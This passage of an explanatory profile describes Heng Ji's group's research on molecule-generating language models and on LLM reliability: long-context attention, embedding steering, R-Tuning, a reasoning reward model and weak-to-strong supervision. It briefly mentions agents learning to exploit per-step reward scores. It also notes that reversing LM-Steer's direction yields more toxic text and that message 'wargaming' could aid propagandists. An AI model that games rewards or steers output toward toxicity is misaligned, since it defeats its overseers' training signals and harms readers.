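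Few molecules had good descriptions, because writing them takes expertise. The team therefore started with T5, an existing language model, and trained it further to fill in hidden parts of ordinary web text and 100 million SMILES strings. This data didn't link molecules to their descriptions. The model learned those links afterwards from a set of 33,010 pairs, 10% of which the team kept for testing. They also removed the molecules' names from the descriptions so that the model had to use the rest of the text.

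Given a description of a molecule, the largest version of MolT5 produced exactly the right string 31.1% of the time, compared with 27.9% for a T5 model of the same size without the extra training on molecules. About 90% of the strings from each model were valid. The extra training therefore helped the largest model only a little, but it raised the smallest model's share of valid strings from 60.8% to 72.1%.

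When given a molecule to describe, MolT5 usually identified its general class but could get the details wrong. It described the dye brilliant cresyl blue as a different blue dye, and it could not describe a lone argon atom. On a measure of how well a description fits its molecule, the largest MolT5 scored 0.582, compared with 0.563 for T5 and 0.609 for the reference descriptions.

This falls short of drug discovery. In the test, MolT5 had to recover molecules that chemists had already found and described, but a new drug has no known answer to check against. When Edwards and colleagues gave it a short, open request, it often returned molecules from its training data. They did not make any of its molecules in a laboratory and warned against medical use without clinical testing.

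Many molecules that language models propose are also hard to make. Carl Edwards and Chi Han worked on this problem with the chemist Martin Burke, whose automated method assembles molecules from ready-made blocks. *mCLM* (Edwards, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaced SMILES with these blocks, so the model builds a molecule from larger parts, as a writer uses words instead of single letters. In the main test, the model could use only blocks that machines can join with three well-understood reactions.

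The team asked mCLM to improve 122 approved drugs on six properties, including the risk of liver injury and the ability to reach the brain. The average improvement was 15.0%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 7.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 made the drugs slightly worse. About four-fifths of mCLM's gain came from two properties. The score for reaching the brain rose from 61.4 to 85.2, and the score for interfering with an enzyme that breaks down drugs fell from 2.1 to 1.4. The second change counts as a one-third improvement, but the original score was already very low.

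Software that plans chemical syntheses found a way to make 98.2% of the mCLM molecules it checked. For two competing models, about 85% of the outputs were both valid and possible to make. This is an advance on MolT5, which took no account of how to make its molecules. However, the property scores are still predictions from other models. The team also used mCLM to redesign evobrutinib, a multiple sclerosis drug whose trials had problems with liver injury. The redesigned version had a lower predicted risk of liver injury, but the team acknowledged that the changes might have harmed other properties.

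The newest system, *MolLingo* (Nguyen and Ji, 2026), uses an ordinary LLM instead of a special chemical language model. It gives the LLM the common names of a molecule's blocks along with their SMILES strings. The cancer drug imatinib, for example, is represented as pyridine, 2-aminopyrimidine, toluene, benzamide and piperazine. One agent searches the scientific literature, a second proposes changes to the molecule and a third coordinates the work.

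MolLingo, when built on GPT-5.4, improved docking scores four times as much as GPT-5.4 did alone. A docking score is a computer's estimate of how well a molecule will bind to a protein, so chemists would still have to make and test the molecules.

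## What have she and her group done and said about the reliability of language models?

SmartBook deals with a language model's mistakes by linking its claims to news articles. Other work from Ji's group changes the models themselves. Chi Han, her doctoral student from 2021 to 2026, compared his research to medicine in *CS PhD student Chi Han diagnoses language models* (Adams, 2024). He wanted to know what each part of a model does so that he could fix a fault without damaging other abilities. He also said that Ji did not press him for more papers when he published slowly at first because he was trying out different directions. His two award-winning papers of 2024 are about handling long texts and controlling a model's style.

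### Handling longer texts

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token it uses attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a weight. In 2023 most models had trained on stretches of fewer than about 4,000 tokens, and on much longer inputs they produced nonsense. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, identified three causes:

- Some tokens are further apart than any in the training texts, which pushes the attention scores to extreme values.
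- The model has to spread its attention over more tokens than it ever did in training.
- The first few tokens of a text have unusual internal representations, and the model works badly without them. A common remedy, which lets the model attend only to recent tokens, removes them.

Han did this work as an intern at Meta. His solution needs no further training. Each token can attend to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, up to the training length L, but not to those in between. The method also caps the distance between two tokens at L. A model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens therefore treats the start of the text as 4,000 tokens away, even when it is a million tokens back.

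Han and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. On scientific papers, the perplexity of Meta's Llama 2 was 3.8 at 4,000 tokens and about 8,500 at 8,000 tokens. With LM-Infinite, it was 3.3 at 8,000 tokens and stayed low on a sequence of 200 million tokens that the team made by joining papers together. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, the method also made text generation 2.7 times faster and cut memory use to less than a seventh.

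In the test that produced the figure of 200 million, the model could not attend to the middle of the input at all. A model can often predict the next token from the nearby text, so the figure does not show that it can use all of a long input. For tasks that depend on the middle, Han and colleagues let the model's upper layers attend to the five tokens there with the highest attention scores. Llama 2 then found a password hidden in inputs of 6,000 to 16,000 tokens 81.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the team instead cut off the beginning of the input. On questions about scientific papers, the two methods scored almost the same, at 31.3 and 30.1.

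Ji told Adams that LM-Infinite could help a model connect an event in the third Harry Potter book with one in the first. That goes well beyond the evidence, because finding a password is much easier than following a plot, and even the longest password test was far shorter than a novel.

Han and Ji returned to the subject in 2025 with *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, a paper on why models can cope with changes in word position. They found that a token's attention score is close to the sum of two parts, one for its position and one for its meaning. The correlation between the real scores and this sum was 0.959. If the two parts are nearly separate, moving a word changes the position part but has little effect on the meaning part. The models' design doesn't force this separation, so they seem to learn it in training.

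### Steering what a model writes

Han's other prize-winning method, LM-Steer, changes a model's style. A language model has an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token v in its vocabulary. It also represents the text so far as a list of numbers, c. The score of v as the next token is c · e_v, where e_v is its embedding, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaced every embedding with a new one:

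e′_v = (I + εW) e_v

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, W is a matrix the program learns, and ε sets the strength and direction of the change. The new score is c · e_v + ε(c · We_v). Because the added term includes c, a word's score can rise in one context and fall in another, whereas a simple blacklist would lower it by the same amount everywhere.

The program learns W by fitting texts in the desired style with a positive ε and texts in the opposite style with a negative one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, W has only 0.2% as many numbers as the model.

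In the main test, models continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and an automatic classifier scored the results for toxicity. For the smallest GPT-2, LM-Steer cut the probability of toxic output from 52.0% to 12.9%, but made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 25.5 to 36.9. With GPT-2 Large, the probability was 8.9%, compared with 12.8% for DExperts, an earlier method.

Human judges saw much less difference. They rated LM-Steer's output as less toxic than GPT-2's in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19.0%, and called the rest ties. There were only four judges, all students, and 50 outputs to compare, so they may have missed rare but serious cases. On sentiment, LM-Steer was better than DExperts at continuing a negative prompt positively, but worse at continuing a positive prompt negatively.

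Since a negative ε gives the opposite style, anyone with a matrix for removing toxic language can also use it to produce more. Ji told Adams about another use, which she called message "wargaming". Before sending a message, a writer could change its stance or sentiment and estimate how people would react, to avoid a backlash. Both health agencies and propagandists might find that useful.

Chi Han's website listed June 2026 as his expected graduation date. The computing college of the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced a talk by him in the final year of his doctorate. It is not clear where he went next.

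### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination by teaching models to recognise questions they can't answer. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology led the work, and Ji and her student Xingyao Wang were co-authors. Wang won a NAACL award in 2024, probably for this paper.

Their argument is that ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, encourages guessing. Every training question comes with an answer, including questions about things the model has never learned, so it never sees an example of admitting ignorance. R-Tuning adds such examples:

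1. The model answers every question in the training set.
2. A program compares its answers with the correct ones. Questions that the model got right go into a "sure" set, and the others go into an "unsure" set.
3. The program keeps the correct answer to each question and adds a second question, which asks whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" for the first set and "I am unsure" for the second.
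4. The model trains on both sets.

In use, the model first gives its answer and then says whether it is sure. The team combined the probabilities of the two replies into a confidence score and measured average precision, which is high when correct answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. They used ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The results for LLaMA-13B, the largest model they tested, were:

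| Average precision | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 67.4 | 77.4 |

The good scores on new subjects suggest that the model learned something general about its own knowledge. Smaller models gained less, and in two of their eight comparisons R-Tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

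Zhang and colleagues also tested unanswerable questions based on a false premise or an invented concept. LLaMA-13B refused at least 95.9% of these after R-Tuning and at most 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the researchers told the ordinarily fine-tuned model in its prompt that it could refuse. These refusal rates are limited evidence of reliability, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. The average precision scores are better evidence, since they also depend on the questions the model gets right.

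One weakness of the method is that some lucky guesses end up in the "sure" set, since a pure guess on a four-choice question is right a quarter of the time. The team also tried a version that asks each question ten times and puts the half with the most varied answers in the "unsure" set. It scored higher than the original in eight of 12 comparisons, but in only two of the six on MMLU, where lucky guesses are most likely. Both versions have only two levels of confidence, "sure" and "unsure", which is crude for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

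### A reward model that gives reasons

R-Tuning needs questions with a known answer or at least a way to compare several attempts. For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model, which scores another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Many reward models output only a number, so it is hard to tell why they prefer one answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, built one that writes out its reasoning before it chooses between two answers. Xiusi Chen was a postdoctoral researcher in Ji's lab, and Ji is the last author. The training has two stages:

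1. A stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives pairs of answers along with the preferred one and writes an argument for that choice. A smaller model learns to imitate about 8,700 of these examples.
2. The smaller model then practises on more pairs through reinforcement learning. It solves maths and coding problems itself before judging the answers. For ordinary conversation, it writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the preferred answer and −1 if it doesn't.

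In one example, a user asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected a long list of symptoms on the grounds that some, including vision loss, were not typical of the disease. A version without the first training stage preferred that list for being comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1's explanation is easier to check than a bare score, but it can still be wrong. Its objection to vision loss is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

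The team compared RM-R1 with other reward models on three benchmarks, which test how often a model picks the better answer:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, from an ordinary Qwen model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, from a reasoning model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

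The last version skipped the first stage because it started from a model that had already learned to reason. RM-R1 had the best average, but its lead came from RM-Bench, especially maths, where it scored 91.8% compared with 73% for the previous best model. An existing model did better on each of the other two benchmarks. The reasoning itself seems to help. When Chen and colleagues trained the ordinary Qwen model on the same data to give only its choice, it averaged 77.4, almost four points lower than RM-R1.

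The main limitation is that the reward depends only on the final choice, so a bad argument for the right answer gets the same reward as a good one. Reasoning also makes each judgement take more computation, and accuracy improved as the team allowed longer outputs, up to about 8,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues suggested extending the approach to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In January 2026, *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* still called this area under-explored. Existing methods gave each step a score, which an agent can learn to exploit, but no written feedback on what had gone wrong.

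### Weak teachers and strong students

All of these methods need someone or something to supply good answers or judgements, which becomes difficult if models can do things that people can't check. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies this problem by having a less capable model supervise a more capable one, with the weaker model standing in for people. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed the original method in 2023. It trains the stronger model directly on the weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones.

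Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Alice*, gave the student a more active part. Shujin Wu did the work as an intern at Illinois and has since become a doctoral student in the lab, and Ji is again the last author. Alice works as follows:

1. The teacher trains on half of the questions, with their correct answers.
2. It answers each of the remaining questions 100 times. A program groups similar answers and takes one from the largest group as the teacher's answer.
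3. Another model compares the groups and writes a short statement of what the teacher is unsure about.
4. The student answers the question itself, reads the teacher's answer and the statement, and writes a final answer.
5. The student trains on its own final answers.

For one question about an Apple product, the teacher was undecided between the iPod and the Apple TV. The student compared what the two devices could stream and correctly chose the Apple TV.

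The largest gains were on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters teaching 3 billion | Llama, 1 billion teaching 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on correct answers | 48.2 | 29.1 |
| Student, original method with reasoning | 57.7 | 40.0 |
| Student, Alice | 72.3 | 68.9 |
| Student, trained on correct answers | 61.3 | 54.0 |

Alice beat the original method by an average of 22.6 points on maths, 12.1 on science questions and 4.0 on general knowledge across all the pairs of models. It did worse only when the small Llama student answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. When the gap between teacher and student was larger, training a medium-sized model first and using it as the next teacher helped.

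Surprisingly, students often did better when trained with Alice than when trained on correct answers. This may be partly because the correct answers in three of the four datasets came without any reasoning, while Alice's students trained on step-by-step solutions. The comparison also leaves out how well the students did before training. They were already capable models, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the teacher.

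A more serious problem is that a model with 70 billion parameters, far more than any teacher or student in the experiment, wrote the statement of uncertainty. Removing that statement lowered the maths score of a student with seven billion parameters from 79.2 to 72.7. The larger model was told to use only what the teacher knew, but it still had to work out which disagreements were important. People supervising a model more capable than themselves could not count on having an even stronger one they trust. Alice is therefore better evidence that students can use hints about a teacher's uncertainty than that a weak teacher can supervise a strong student alone.

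*Allspark* (September 2026) trains the weak teacher instead. The teacher and student take turns writing parts of a solution, and the student gives the final answer. In training, a frozen copy of the original teacher plays the student, and the teacher learns to write the parts that lead to correct answers. The trained teacher could then help a stronger student without changing that student, but training the teacher still requires problems with checkable answers.

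### Ji's public statements

In 2023, Ji told Amazon Science that the difficulty of finding reliable information would become "a serious societal problem" if researchers did not work on it. She saw a trade-off between creativity and truthfulness in AI, but believed that new algorithms could achieve both.

Her group's results since then give some support to both halves of that view. R-Tuning often made a model's confidence more informative without a separate fact-checking system, but it did so by teaching the model to hold back more often, which makes it less useful for brainstorming. LM-Steer made text less toxic but also somewhat less fluent.

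In the same interview, she advised students to stay optimistic. She acknowledged that the rise of LLMs had hit many of them hard, especially those halfway through a thesis, and seemed to close some lines of research. But she thought it opened others, including reasoning across documents, correcting factual errors and understanding LLMs in theory, which is the subject of much of Han's work. She also recommended combining academic and industry research, quoting a Chinese proverb that frequent moves kill a tree but make a person prosper.

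In her interviews with Amazon Science and Adams, she discusses false information, long documents and the effects of messages on people. Neither interview deals with catastrophic or existential risk from AI.

According to Ji's official biography, a US House committee invited her to testify in 2023, but it is unclear whether she did.
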